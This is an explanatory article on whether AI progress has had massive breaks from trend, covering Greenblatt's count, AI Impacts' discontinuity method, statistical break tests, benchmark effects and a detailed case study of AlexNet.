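# Breaks from trend in AI progress: AlexNet, generative pretraining and the other candidates

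## The claim that AI has had two massive breaks from trend

Forecasters often describe progress in artificial intelligence (AI) by its trend, the path that a measure of capability would follow if it kept improving as it had before. A break is a lasting departure from that path, either a one-time jump or a change in the rate of progress. A massive break is one large enough to make forecasts based on the old trend unreliable. Researchers disagree about how many breaks AI has had, and the answer affects how much to trust forecasts that extend today's trend.

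In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (September 2025), Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety and security organisation, counted perhaps two massive breaks from trend in the last twenty or so years. One was "deep learning at substantial scale", starting with the image-recognition program AlexNet in 2012. The other, which he prefaced with "(maybe?)", was the scaling up of generative pretraining, starting with OpenAI's language model GPT-1 in 2018. He made the remark in parentheses, in a Redwood Research post about something else, and offered no measurements to support it.

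### How AI systems learn

AlexNet and GPT-1 are both neural networks. A neural network is a program built from layers of simple connected units. The strengths of the connections, called weights, determine the output for a given input. Phone software that groups photos by face usually uses a neural network. In an image network, the first layers might detect edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers combine these into patterns such as faces, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts.

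Those patterns come from training rather than being written in by hand. During training, the network makes a guess, and an algorithm compares it with the desired answer and adjusts the weights so that the next guess will be slightly better. An email filter can learn this way from messages that people have marked as junk. Deep learning means training networks with many layers.

Training compute is the number of operations used to train a model. Greenblatt put this at about 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3, a language model from 2020, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt*, a 2026 interview. If all eight billion people on Earth did one sum a second, they would need more than a million years to do that many. Training compute for the largest models has grown about 4.5-fold a year, according to an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that Greenblatt cited in Redwood Research's *What's going on with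 AI progress and trends?* (2025).

Developers build a modern language model in stages. In generative pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge body of writing. Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model attempts a task, and the training process strengthens whatever led to a good result, without giving the model a worked answer to copy. Researchers measure a model's progress with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring.

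### Why a steady trend can contain large advances

Greenblatt's post was about reinforcement learning, which companies were using to make models better at software engineering. This training required environments, which are tasks with an automatic check, such as a faulty program and a set of tests that the repaired version must pass. Some people had told him that the environments so far were poor because companies could not find enough decent ones quickly. They argued that capabilities would jump once companies had good ones.

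He agreed that better environments would drive a substantial part of progress over the next year or two, but doubted that they would push progress above the trend. He thought companies had probably been improving their environments already in late 2024 and 2025, so that the pace of progress in those months already included the effect.

Greenblatt's general argument is that a straight line on a chart of AI progress is the sum of many hard-won advances, a good number of which looked enormous to the people who made them. Without them, the line would have flattened. A new advance therefore keeps the line straight, and its arrival is no reason to expect an upward break from the trend. He also argued that if researchers had no promising ideas in view, that would be a reason to expect a slowdown. He thought the supply of advances could keep up because the total effort going into AI grows exponentially.

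Greenblatt argued that even if companies had neglected environments until recently, the extra effort would have to come from other work, which was probably not much less productive. A jump in progress would require environments to be a far better use of money and people than the work they displaced. That could be true, but he saw little public evidence for it.

Greenblatt also estimated the size of some advances that people expected to change everything. AI companies often bungle their largest training runs, and some people hoped they would soon stop. He found it hard to imagine this increasing effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) more than fourfold, which he equated with about half a year of ordinary progress. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that effective compute grows roughly tenfold a year. At that rate a fourfold gain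 takes about seven months, so his conversion looks about right. He was even less impressed by talk of an internal OpenAI advance behind the company's gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. He guessed that it was worth less than a quarter of a year of progress in software engineering, though he remarked that a quarter of a year of progress feels huge from the inside.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic released in 2026, was around seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 on a combined index of about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks. This advance was large enough for people in the field to notice, but seven months is a small error in a decade-long forecast.

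An obvious weakness of the argument is that almost any advance can pass for part of the trend after the event, so the argument is only informative if someone says beforehand what would count against it. Greenblatt had done some of this. At the start of 2025 he thought it plausible that a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning would produce a very fast year, with models completing eight-hour software tasks about half the time by August. Models fell short of that, though progress in 2025 was somewhat faster than before. He classed reasoning models, which had been trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in steps before answering, as "somewhat above trend" but not a massive break. One predicted jump that didn't happen is fairly weak evidence for a general rule, though, and he allowed that advances could peter out, that the trend could level off or steepen, and that a big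 enough breakthrough could still break it.

### What the count is a count of

Greenblatt narrowed the claim two months later in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (November 2025). Anthropic had forecast "powerful AI", meaning systems at or above the level of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, for late 2026 or early 2027. Greenblatt put the chance of this by early 2027 at about 6% and thought it would probably need an algorithmic breakthrough. He wrote that massive breakthroughs are rare, "at least with respect to automation of software engineering", and happen closer to once a decade than once every couple of years.

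Under this qualification, an advance could transform image generation or the prediction of protein structures and still not belong in Greenblatt's count, if it did little to help AI write software. The qualification also makes the count harder to check. AlexNet recognised images, and no AI system of 2012 could do a programmer's job, so AlexNet can qualify only through what its methods later made possible. The measure of software ability that Greenblatt mostly relies on starts too late to help, because its earliest data point is GPT-2, from 2019, and both of his breaks had begun by then.

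### Why the number matters to forecasters

A forecaster who expects AI to follow its trend can extend the trend line to estimate when AI will reach a milestone. AI could also reach that milestone through a break from trend, and how much weight to give that possibility depends a good deal on how often breaks have happened. Past frequency is only a starting point, but nobody has a much better guide. Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, judged it nearly impossible to predict true paradigm changes or their effects.

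Greenblatt's forecasts show how much this can matter. The milestone he cares about most is full automation of AI research and development, when AI systems could keep improving AI without human help. He tracks progress towards it by time horizon, the length of the tasks, measured in human working time, that a model can complete at a stated success rate. The research organisation METR publishes the main estimates. In August 2025 he expected the time horizon to double about every 170 days, which would bring models to an 80% success rate on month-long tasks in about four years. Reaching that level by the start of 2028 would require a doubling every 96 days. Even then he expected more than a year to pass before AI could do all the engineering involved in research, and some months more before it could do the research as a whole.

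Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) concluded that steady progress would probably be too slow to bring full automation before 2028, and that most scenarios in which it came that early involved a "reasonably large trend-breaking breakthrough". It put the chance of full automation at about 15% by the start of 2029 and 45% by the start of 2033. A forecaster who thought that AI had never had a massive break from trend would have less reason to put the 2029 figure as high as 15%.

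In April 2026, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering), he nearly doubled his estimate of the chance of full automation by the end of 2028, to a little under 30%. Several models in a row had beaten his expectations, time horizons had doubled roughly every three and a half months during 2025, and AI systems were completing programming projects that would take people months, provided the results were easy to check. He thought each doubling on such projects was coming more easily than the one before. He did not cite a new massive break. A trend can evidently steepen without any single breakthrough, and a forecast that treats breakthroughs as the only source of acceleration will miss this. In the 2026 interview he still expected full automation only around 2030 or 2031.

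AI researchers disagree about whether automating AI research requires a break from trend. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), some participants saw a fairly clear and continuous path. Others saw large obstacles, and one of them spoke of a "quantum leap".

### The rival counts

Few authors have replied directly to Greenblatt's count. Most alternatives come from people writing about other topics, and they do not all count the same kind of thing.

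Someone who counts **no** breaks can cite Genewein and colleagues, who attributed the steady gains in algorithmic efficiency (the fall in training compute needed for a given result) largely to the accumulation of many small changes, and much less to a few breakthroughs. They were not counting breaks in capability, so concluding from their finding that there were none is the reader's own inference.

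One could count only AlexNet as a break and exclude generative pretraining, which Greenblatt himself marked as doubtful. On this view, generative pretraining continued an existing trend by applying deep learning to text with more data and compute.

Lists of more than two breakthroughs differ in what they include. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) names three major ones in 14 years: AlexNet, the Transformer (a 2017 network design that most leading models now use) and large language models. Its evidence came from 7.2 million computer science papers, so it concerns what researchers wrote about more than what AI systems could do. Jack Morris's 2025 Freethink essay, *There are no new ideas in AI*, lists four and ties each to a new source of data: deep neural networks to a large collection of labelled images, Transformers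 and large language models (counted as one) to the text of the web, reinforcement learning from human feedback to people's ratings of a model's answers, and reasoning models to programs, such as calculators and compilers, that can check an answer.

The longer lists conflict most directly with Greenblatt's over reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four capability measures. The data best fit a one-time jump when reasoning models arrived, followed by a trend two to three times as steep. Seven months before the paper came out, Greenblatt had called the same development somewhat above trend. The three measures lean heavily on programming and mathematics, so the speed-up may be narrower than it looks.

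Counting many breaks from trend starts to resemble counting none. If large advances arrive every year or two, the long-run trend already includes them, and another one on schedule is no reason to change a forecast.

These totals differ partly because people disagree about facts, such as how fast image recognition was improving before 2012 or how well language models were doing before GPT-1. But much of the difference comes from what people count. Lu and colleagues treat the Transformer and large language models as separate breakthroughs, Morris combines them, and Greenblatt dates his second break from GPT-1, which used the Transformer but came a year after it. People also disagree about whether a break needs a new idea or whether spending far more on computing than anyone had before is enough, and about whether a jump in image recognition counts as a jump in AI. Settling any of this requires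 first deciding which measure to plot, and how far and for how long it must depart from its earlier trend.

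## How a break is told from a trend

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI is likely to develop, has measured sudden advances in technologies from cotton gins to nuclear weapons to learn how common they had been, as a baseline for judging whether AI would have one. Economists have statistical tests for finding breaks. Both approaches work best on long, tidy records, which are rare in AI.

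### Measuring a jump in years

The procedure in AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* starts from a record of the best known result at each date, such as the height of the world's tallest structure. A researcher decides whether the points so far look more like a straight line or an exponential curve, which grows by the same percentage every year. The researcher then works out the average yearly progress over the stretch that seems to belong to that trend. The size of a jump is:

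years of progress = (new result − last result) ÷ old yearly rate − years since the last result

Suppose the last record was 600 units, set five years ago, the trend was rising by 2 units a year, and a new invention reaches 800. The trend would have reached 610 by now, so the invention is 190 units ahead of it, or 95 years of progress at the old rate. For an exponential trend, the same calculation works on the logarithms of the results.

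Because of the subtraction, a field that makes no progress for a century and then catches up to its trend all at once scores zero.

AI Impacts calls a jump a discontinuity, moderate if it equals 10 to 100 years of progress and large if it equals at least 100. The researchers call a discontinuity robust if one of them judged it a clear departure from an established trend. They need this label because many curves fit a patchy or noisy record, and a new point will usually miss whichever curve the researcher picked.

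*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reported results for 37 technological trends (38 by the count elsewhere in the project). Ten events caused large robust discontinuities and five caused moderate robust ones. Another 48 events, about three-quarters of all the apparent jumps, put a trend at least ten years ahead of the researchers' best guess, but the earlier record was too unclear to establish the trend with confidence, so these jumps didn't mean much.

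An advance's fame turned out to be a poor guide to whether it broke from trend. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per unit weight of explosive, but penicillin produced no discontinuity in American deaths from syphilis. The ratings of chess programs rose so smoothly that a point four years ahead of the trend, in 2008, stood out. AlexNet was also only a few years ahead, measured against a very short trend.

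AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) reports that about a third of the trends it examined had at least one large robust discontinuity, and that the average trend had roughly one per thousand years. It treats these figures as a loose upper bound, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps.

The ten-year threshold is also very high for a field that moves as fast as AI. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimated, a ten-year jump would equal a sudden ten-billion-fold increase. A three-year jump would fall well short of the threshold but would still invalidate most forecasts of what AI will do by the end of the decade.

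### How much the fitted curve matters

When Isambard Kingdom Brunel's iron steamship Great Eastern first floated in 1858, it had roughly six times the volume of its nearest rival. AI Impacts had no long record of the world's largest ships, so its *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) compared the Great Eastern with the Royal Navy's biggest warships, which three years earlier had been about as big as the largest civilian ship. The Great Eastern was 416 years ahead of an exponential trend in cargo capacity and 407 years ahead in weight.

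But the warships' growth looks closer to a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The researchers found that one divided by the cube of tonnage fell in a roughly straight line, which would have reached zero, meaning ships of unlimited size, in about 1869. The Great Eastern was only 11 or 13 years ahead of this curve, depending on the measure. Even a much larger ship could hardly have been further ahead, because the curve passes every size within about eleven years.

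Nobody built a longer ship until 1899, so the jump was unusual and the hyperbola was not the true trend. A curve can fit the past well and make a jump almost disappear, yet still be useless for forecasting. This is a reason to check a jump against several plausible curves, and to distrust any curve that soon predicts absurd values.

The choice of measure matters too. Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous Progress* puts the same ship about 40 years ahead of trend by length. The Great Eastern was not quite twice as long as earlier ships, but volume grows with roughly the cube of length, so such a ship could hold six times as much.

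### Jumps and changes of slope

High-temperature superconductors seem to have had both kinds of break, a one-time jump and then a steeper trend. A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature, and since 1911 physicists have been looking for materials that work at higher temperatures. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* put the old rate of progress at 0.41 kelvin a year (a kelvin is the same size as a degree Celsius). The record was 35 kelvin in 1986, and the next year a new ceramic reached 93. At the old rate, that 58-kelvin increase would have taken about 141 years. It took one year, so the jump put the record 140 years ahead of the old trend.

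After that, the researchers calculated, the record rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, about fourteen times the old rate. At that rate, the steeper slope would add as much as the jump had in about eleven years. A forecaster who noticed the jump but missed the change of slope would have been roughly right for a few years and then increasingly wrong. But 5.7 is probably too high, because the researchers started the new trend in 1986 and so included the jump itself. With few data points, it is hard to say how much of a sudden improvement comes from the jump and how much from the new slope.

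Grace noticed that 15 of the trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and that in 14 of these a sharp change coincided with a discontinuity. She called this a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds up, a discontinuity is a sign that more fast progress is coming.

The formula for jumps can miss a change of slope, so a test for slope has to compare whole stretches of data. Around the time of the first jet-propelled cars, progress in the land speed record went from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year. Yet no single record was ten years ahead of a straight line through all the earlier ones, because the new records followed one another so closely. AI companies release new models every few months, so a faster pace of AI progress could easily produce many results slightly above the line and none far above it.

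### Statistical tests for breaks

Economists call a lasting change in a trend or relationship a structural break, and one of their most common tests for it is the Chow test. Hansen (1992) describes it as a test for a single change at a known date. The analyst splits the data at that date and checks whether two separate lines fit much better than one. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, gives a version that amounts to this:

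F = [(S₁ − S₂) ÷ k] ÷ [S₂ ÷ (n − m)]

S₁ is the total squared error around one line through all the data, and S₂ is the total around two lines. There are n data points, the two lines together have m coefficients, and k of the coefficients can change at the break. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so F divides the improvement from the second line by the noise that remains. A large F means chance would rarely produce so big an improvement.

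Two straight lines have four coefficients, so they fit four data points perfectly. That leaves no noise to compare the improvement with, so the test is impossible. With six or seven points the analyst can calculate F, but one odd result may determine the answer.

The Chow test also requires the analyst to pick the date without having looked at the data. Hansen's example is the oil shock of 1974, which economists associate with a slowdown because they saw growth slow afterwards. They therefore cannot use the same growth figures for an ordinary test of whether 1974 mattered. Christiano (1988), in *Searching for a Break in GNP*, made this objection to the evidence for a break in American economic growth after the Second World War, and concluded that the evidence was too weak to justify abandoning a steady trend. The objection also applies to 2012. People single out AlexNet because of what happened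 after it, so a Chow test at that date would make the case for a break look stronger than it is.

The usual remedy is to treat the date of the break as unknown. The analyst runs the test at every date except those near the two ends of the series, takes the largest result, and compares it with a higher threshold than a single test would need, because the largest of many results is often large by luck. Twenty independent tests at the usual 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time. Tests at neighbouring dates overlap, so the real rate is lower, but still well above 5%.

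Even this can fail when there are few data points, and a yearly AI competition might supply only ten. The problem can arise even with about 200. In his 2012 lecture, Hansen tested for a break in an equation for forecasting American GDP, using quarterly figures from 1960 to 2011. By the standard tables, a result as large as his had a 0.8% probability if there was no break. When he estimated the probability by simulating data without a break, it rose to 10.6%, which most economists would not accept as evidence of a break.

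Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the approach to several breaks at unknown dates. Boldea and Hall (2025) explain the procedure in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics*. The analyst first tests a steady trend against one with breaks. If the test rejects the steady trend, the analyst compares one break with two, then two with three, and so on until another break no longer improves the fit enough or the count reaches a maximum, usually five. For each number of breaks, a computer finds the dates that leave the smallest total squared error. Each test adds to the risk of a false alarm, so Boldea and Hall suggest a 1% significance level for each of five tests, to hold the overall risk to 5%.

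This method is poorly suited to deciding whether AI has had no breaks, two or five when there are only a few yearly results. Analysts commonly require each segment to contain at least 15% of the data. With twelve yearly results, a segment can have as few as two points, and a straight line fits any two points perfectly.

Some false alarms come from the kind of data involved. *Spurious Break* (1995) studied series in which shocks never fade, such as one where each value is the previous value plus a random step. It found that analysts can find a break near the middle of such a series when there is none. AI records may well behave like this, since each new system builds on the last.

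The tests are also weak at finding breaks near the end of a series, where the newest candidates are. The dates they give can be imprecise too. Hansen calculated the margin of error for the date of his possible GDP break in two standard ways, and got 1979 to 1982 with one and 1981 to 2011 with the other. Statistics of this kind will not settle whether a break began with the Transformer in 2017 or GPT-1 in 2018.

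### How benchmarks hide breaks and create them

Researchers seldom design a benchmark to detect breaks. A test on which every system scores zero is not much use to a developer, so people tend to adopt a benchmark around when systems start to improve on it. The record then begins as scores start to rise, and nobody can tell whether progress is faster than it was before.

Scores also have a ceiling. If a system starts by solving 1% of the tasks, and its odds of solving a task double every year, it will score 1%, 7%, 39%, 84% and 98% at three-year intervals. The improvement is steady, but the chart appears to show a sudden acceleration followed by a slowdown. A real break after systems reached 98% would barely show.

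Researchers' incentives can also hide breaks. In his post *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks*, Ryan Greenblatt gives the example of batch normalisation, a method that makes networks easier to train. He considered it a fairly large advance, since removing it would badly hurt the image-recognition systems of the time. But the paper that introduced it reported an error of 4.82% on ImageNet, the standard image-recognition benchmark, only slightly below the previous record of 4.94%. Greenblatt thought the researchers had probably stopped improving their system once they beat the record. The rest of the benefit then appeared in other people's later systems, so one large advance showed up on the benchmark as a series of small ones.

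Greenblatt conceded that this works less well when beating the record by a wide margin is easy, so it can hide a moderate break better than a massive one. It is still a reason to doubt that smooth benchmark records prove smooth progress, and Greenblatt later relied on smooth trends to argue that massive breaks are rare.

A pass mark can have the opposite effect and turn steady progress into a jump. Grace's example is the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further since 1903, but none could set a speed record for crossing the ocean until it could fly about 1,600 miles. When one did, the record speed roughly quadrupled. AI benchmarks that give no credit for partly finished tasks can have the same effect. A model that gets nine steps out of ten right scores nothing, so a small improvement in reliability looks like a new ability.

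### Six tests for a candidate

Nobody has published a standard procedure for deciding whether an advance in AI was a break. This article compares the candidates using the six tests below. The first three follow from published work on discontinuities and structural breaks. The last three are this article's own, though parts of them have precedents. A candidate must pass the tests for size and persistence to count as a massive break, and the other tests affect how much weight a forecaster should give it.

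1. Size. The unit is AI Impacts' years of progress, or the extra progress that a steeper slope adds over the period of the forecast. Small breaks are best ignored even when they are real, because a forecaster who discards the data from before a break has fewer points left for estimating the new trend. Boot and Pick (2019), in *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?*, found that breaks large enough to matter for forecasting are much rarer in economic data than standard tests suggest. No source gives a threshold for AI. A reasonable one is a jump that would shift a forecast date by about a third of its distance, such as three years on a ten-year forecast.

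2. Robustness to the choice of measure and curve. The advance should stand out on more than one natural measure of the same ability, and against every curve that fits the earlier data and gives sensible forecasts. The Great Eastern shows how far the answer can move.

3. Persistence. Later results should stay above the old trend. AI Impacts does not require this, and the Great Eastern is on its list of large robust discontinuities even though other shipbuilders took about forty years to catch up. The economists' tests can go wrong here too. *Is there a trend break in US GNP?* reports simulations in which wars and depressions had only temporary effects, and a widely used test often mistook them for breaks in the trend.

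4. Breadth across tasks. A break in AI should appear in several kinds of task, and at about the same time. There is some statistical support for looking at tasks together: Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, explain that analysts can date a shared break more precisely from several series than from one. The series need to be reasonably different, however. Two programming benchmarks that reward the same skill are close to being one piece of evidence.

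5. What remains after allowing for extra money and computing. AI Impacts showed an interest in this when, in a passage that Sempere quotes, it asked about the jump in the playing strength of Go programs "adjusted for hardware". It did not adjust its figure for nuclear weapons, which came out of a project costing about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. A jump that spending explains is still a jump in capability. But a forecaster could have seen it coming by watching budgets, and it can only happen again if budgets can leap again.

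6. Whether forecasts written beforehand missed it. Someone who made a forecast in advance could not choose the curve or the date with hindsight. This test can also show that a huge jump should have surprised nobody. The first intercontinental missiles cut the time needed to deliver a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes, but Grace pointed out that anyone comparing the trends for rockets and aeroplanes could plausibly have predicted a jump. The test only works if somebody wrote a forecast down, and one person's bad guess says little about what the field expected.

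## AlexNet and deep learning at scale

Greenblatt, Morris, and Lu and colleagues count different numbers of breaks, but each of their lists begins with the arrival of deep learning in image recognition. People usually date this to 2012, when a neural network from the University of Toronto won an annual image-recognition contest by a wide margin. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) described the network, now called AlexNet after the paper's lead author, Alex Krizhevsky.

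### Image recognition before 2012

In 2011, a program for naming the object in a photograph usually had two parts. The first part, which people designed by hand, described small patches of the image with numbers called features. The most popular features recorded which way the edges in each patch ran, so a photograph of a fence would score highly for vertical edges. The second part, a classifier, learned from labelled photographs which features went with which objects. Researchers call these classifiers shallow because most of them multiplied each feature by a weight and added the results.

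The University of Oxford's entry in the 2012 ImageNet contest was typical. According to the team's description on the official results page, the program recorded edges and colours in patches of several sizes. It summarised the edges and the colours in separate lists of about 135,000 numbers each, and used a separate linear classifier for each kind of object.

Neural networks were an old idea by then. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* recounts that networks designed by the computer scientist Yann LeCun at one point read more than a tenth of all cheques deposited in the United States. These networks did badly on larger and more complicated images, and most researchers lost interest. A 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* recalls that the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun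 and his collaborators on the grounds that it used neural networks and so offered no insight into how to design a vision system.

The contest grew out of ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled photographs in nearly 22,000 categories. Fei-Fei Li, then a professor at Princeton, began the collection in 2007. She and her student Jia Deng worked out that labelling the images with undergraduates' help would take more than 18 years. Instead, they hired people through Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs and finished in two years.

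From 2010, Li's team ran a yearly contest on part of the collection, with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. Each program could make five guesses about each test image, and its top-5 error was the share of images for which all five were wrong. The winning error was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, according to the organisers' review, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). Both winners used hand-designed features. Li later wrote that after two years of such results it was time to wonder whether her team had lost its bet on ImageNet.

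### How AlexNet worked

AlexNet learned its features from labelled photographs instead of using hand-designed ones. Its input was the colour values of the pixels, 150,528 numbers for an image 224 pixels square.

The first five of AlexNet's eight layers were convolutional, meaning that they detected small patterns anywhere in the image. The first layer had 96 filters, each a grid of weights 11 pixels square, with separate weights for red, green and blue. The network placed a filter over one corner of the image, multiplied each pixel value by the corresponding weight and added up the results. A high total meant that the patch resembled the filter's pattern. The network then moved the filter four pixels along and repeated the calculation until it had covered the image. During training, these filters became detectors for edges at various angles and for blobs of colour. Each later convolutional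 layer detected patterns in the previous layer's results.

A filter uses the same weights everywhere, so the whole first layer needed only about 35,000 of them. Three of the convolutional layers had a pooling step, which kept the largest value in each small neighbourhood, making a pattern's exact position matter less. The last three layers were fully connected, meaning that each unit took input from every unit in the layer before. The final layer gave a probability for each of the 1,000 categories. AlexNet had about 60 million weights in total, most of them in the first fully connected layer. A network that LeCun described in 1998 had seven layers, one fewer than AlexNet, but only 60,000 weights.

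Training a network of this size took several techniques, none of them entirely new. Units in earlier networks usually passed their totals through a curve that flattens out at both ends. On the flat parts, changing a weight hardly changes the output, so learning is slow. AlexNet used rectified linear units, which output the total if it is positive and zero if it is not:

f(x) = max(0, x)

In a test on a smaller network, this change made training six times faster. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that they could not have experimented with such large networks without it.

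The researchers trained AlexNet on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics chips (GPUs), which Nvidia sold for video games. A GPU does many simple calculations at once, as training a neural network requires. Each GPU had only three gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole network, so the researchers put half of the filters on each one and had the two exchange results only at certain layers. Training took five or six days and went through the images about 90 times.

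With 60 million weights and 1.2 million images, a network can overfit, meaning that it memorises its training examples and then fails on new ones. The researchers used two main methods to reduce overfitting in AlexNet. The first was data augmentation, which makes extra training images by altering the real ones. They cut random squares out of each photograph, flipped some left to right and varied the colours slightly. The second was dropout, which switched off a random half of the units in the first two fully connected layers at each training step, so that no unit could depend on particular others being there. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps, but without it the network overfitted badly.

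One such network had a top-5 error of 18.2%. Averaging the predictions of five similar networks reduced this to 16.4%, and adding two networks trained on more of ImageNet's photographs reduced it to 15.3%. The second-placed team, from the University of Tokyo, had an error of 26.2%. The fairest comparison is between 16.4% and 26.2%, because the 15.3% result relied on the extra photographs.

No single change explains such a wide gap. Spreading a bigger network over two chips cut the error rate by 1.2 points, evening out the strength of neighbouring units' responses cut it by another 1.2, and changing the pooling cut it by 0.3. This fits Greenblatt's view that progress is the sum of many advances, though here most of the gain came in a single competition entry.

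Some of AlexNet's lead also came from data augmentation, which its rivals could have used too. *Return of the Devil in the Details* (Chatfield, Simonyan and colleagues, 2014) compared deep networks with hand-designed features under the same conditions and found that augmentation gave the older methods a similar boost.

### The evidence for a break

In 2012, the four best teams after AlexNet's had errors between 26.2% and 29.6%, so they were closer to one another than the best of them was to AlexNet. Luck in the choice of test images can't explain the gap, because Russakovsky and colleagues estimated AlexNet's error to within about 0.4 percentage points at 99.9% confidence. An enlarged version of AlexNet also cut the best published top-5 error from 60.9% to 40.9% on a much larger set of 8.9 million photographs in more than 10,000 categories.

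AlexNet was trained on two gaming chips in less than a week, so it did not need a large budget. Some of its rivals also had such chips. The University of Amsterdam's team had used one in 2011 to train a classifier on hand-designed features.

The strongest evidence comes from the years after the contest. The vast majority of entrants used deep convolutional networks in 2013, and almost all did in 2014. The winning error rates below come from Russakovsky and colleagues for 2010 to 2014, and from the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) for later years.

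| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Fall since the previous winner listed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 | NEC and others (hand-designed features) | 28.2% | |
| 2011 | Xerox (hand-designed features) | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 29% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 43% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | 47% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% | 37% (two years) |

A trained person has an error rate of about 5% on this task. The organisers ended the classification contest after 2017 because it had little left to measure.

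On this benchmark, the faster rate of improvement after AlexNet mattered more than AlexNet's initial jump. AlexNet's improvement was proportionally smaller than those of 2014 and 2015. If AlexNet had been a one-time jump and the old rate of improvement had then resumed, the winning error in 2015 would have been about 12.6% instead of 3.57%.

AlexNet accounts for only part of that steeper slope. Later winners contributed their own ideas, and the contest became much more popular. It drew 24 teams in 2013, compared with 21 in the previous three years combined, and 36 in 2014. More entrants would probably have brought the error down somewhat faster with any method. But AlexNet is a large part of the reason they entered, and nearly all of them worked on deep networks.

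At the workshop where Krizhevsky presented the results, researchers argued about whether the success would carry over to other tasks. Jitendra Malik, a Berkeley vision researcher who had been a sceptic, described the debate in Communications of the ACM. Some people wondered whether other groups could reproduce the result. Others doubted that a network good at naming the main object in a photograph would also be good at object detection, which means finding every object and marking where it is.

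Malik helped to settle the matter with *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013), which he co-authored. The paper tested AlexNet's design on PASCAL VOC, the standard benchmark for detection. The researchers' program picked out about 2,000 regions of each image that might contain an object, ran each region through the network, and passed the results to simple linear classifiers. PASCAL had too few labelled images to train a large network, so they first trained the network on ImageNet and then adjusted it using PASCAL's images.

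On the 2010 version of the benchmark, this program scored 53.7 out of 100, and the best earlier method scored 40.4. That 13.3-point lead was nearly twice the 7-point range among the older methods in the comparison, the lowest of which scored 33.4. The result also showed that what a network had learned from one set of photographs was useful on another task, which helped deep learning spread to problems with little data of their own.

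Deep learning was also spreading beyond images. Communications of the ACM reported breakthroughs in speech recognition and language processing after 2012. Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu put deep networks into wide use, and machine translation followed some years later. This is weaker evidence of a break from trend in 2012 than the vision results, because it shows that the method was general but not that each field left its old trend at the same time, or by how much.

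### Three, four or six years ahead

The main evidence against a massive break is AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, which found that AlexNet was three, four or six years ahead of trend, depending on the scale. AI Impacts requires ten years for even a moderate discontinuity.

The simplest calculation uses the error rate itself. The winning error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011, or 2.4 points in a year. At that rate it would have reached 23.4% in 2012. AlexNet's 16.4% was 7.0 points lower, equal to 2.9 years of progress at the earlier rate.

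The error rate is probably the wrong scale, however, because going from 50% errors to 49% is much easier than going from 2% to 1%. AI Impacts therefore also used the logarithm of the error rate, on which every halving counts the same, and the reciprocal of the error rate, which is the average number of images per mistake. The reciprocal was 3.5 for the 2010 winner, 3.9 for the 2011 winner and 6.1 for AlexNet.

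The table below works through all three scales. The last column extends the calculation to GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, using the same old trend.

| Scale | Change from 2010 to 2011 | Expected error in 2012 | AlexNet's lead in 2012 | GoogLeNet's lead in 2014 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error rate | 2.4 points lower | 23.4% | 2.9 years | 5.0 years |
| Logarithm | 8.5% lower | 23.6% | 4.1 years | 12.2 years |
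| Reciprocal | 0.33 more images per mistake | 23.8% | 5.7 years | 30.5 years |

The first row could not have shown a ten-year jump, because the old trend would have reached zero errors by 2022. Even a program that made no mistakes in 2012 would have been only 9.75 years ahead. The logarithm and the reciprocal have no such limit, so AlexNet's modest scores on them are more informative.

All three rows depend on a trend with only two points, and AI Impacts (2020) acknowledged that the shape of the earlier curve was "entirely ambiguous". Small changes to either point change the results a lot. On the error-rate scale, AlexNet would have been 6.4 years ahead if the 2011 winner's error rate had been 26.8% instead of 25.8%, and 1.5 years ahead if that rate had been 24.8%.

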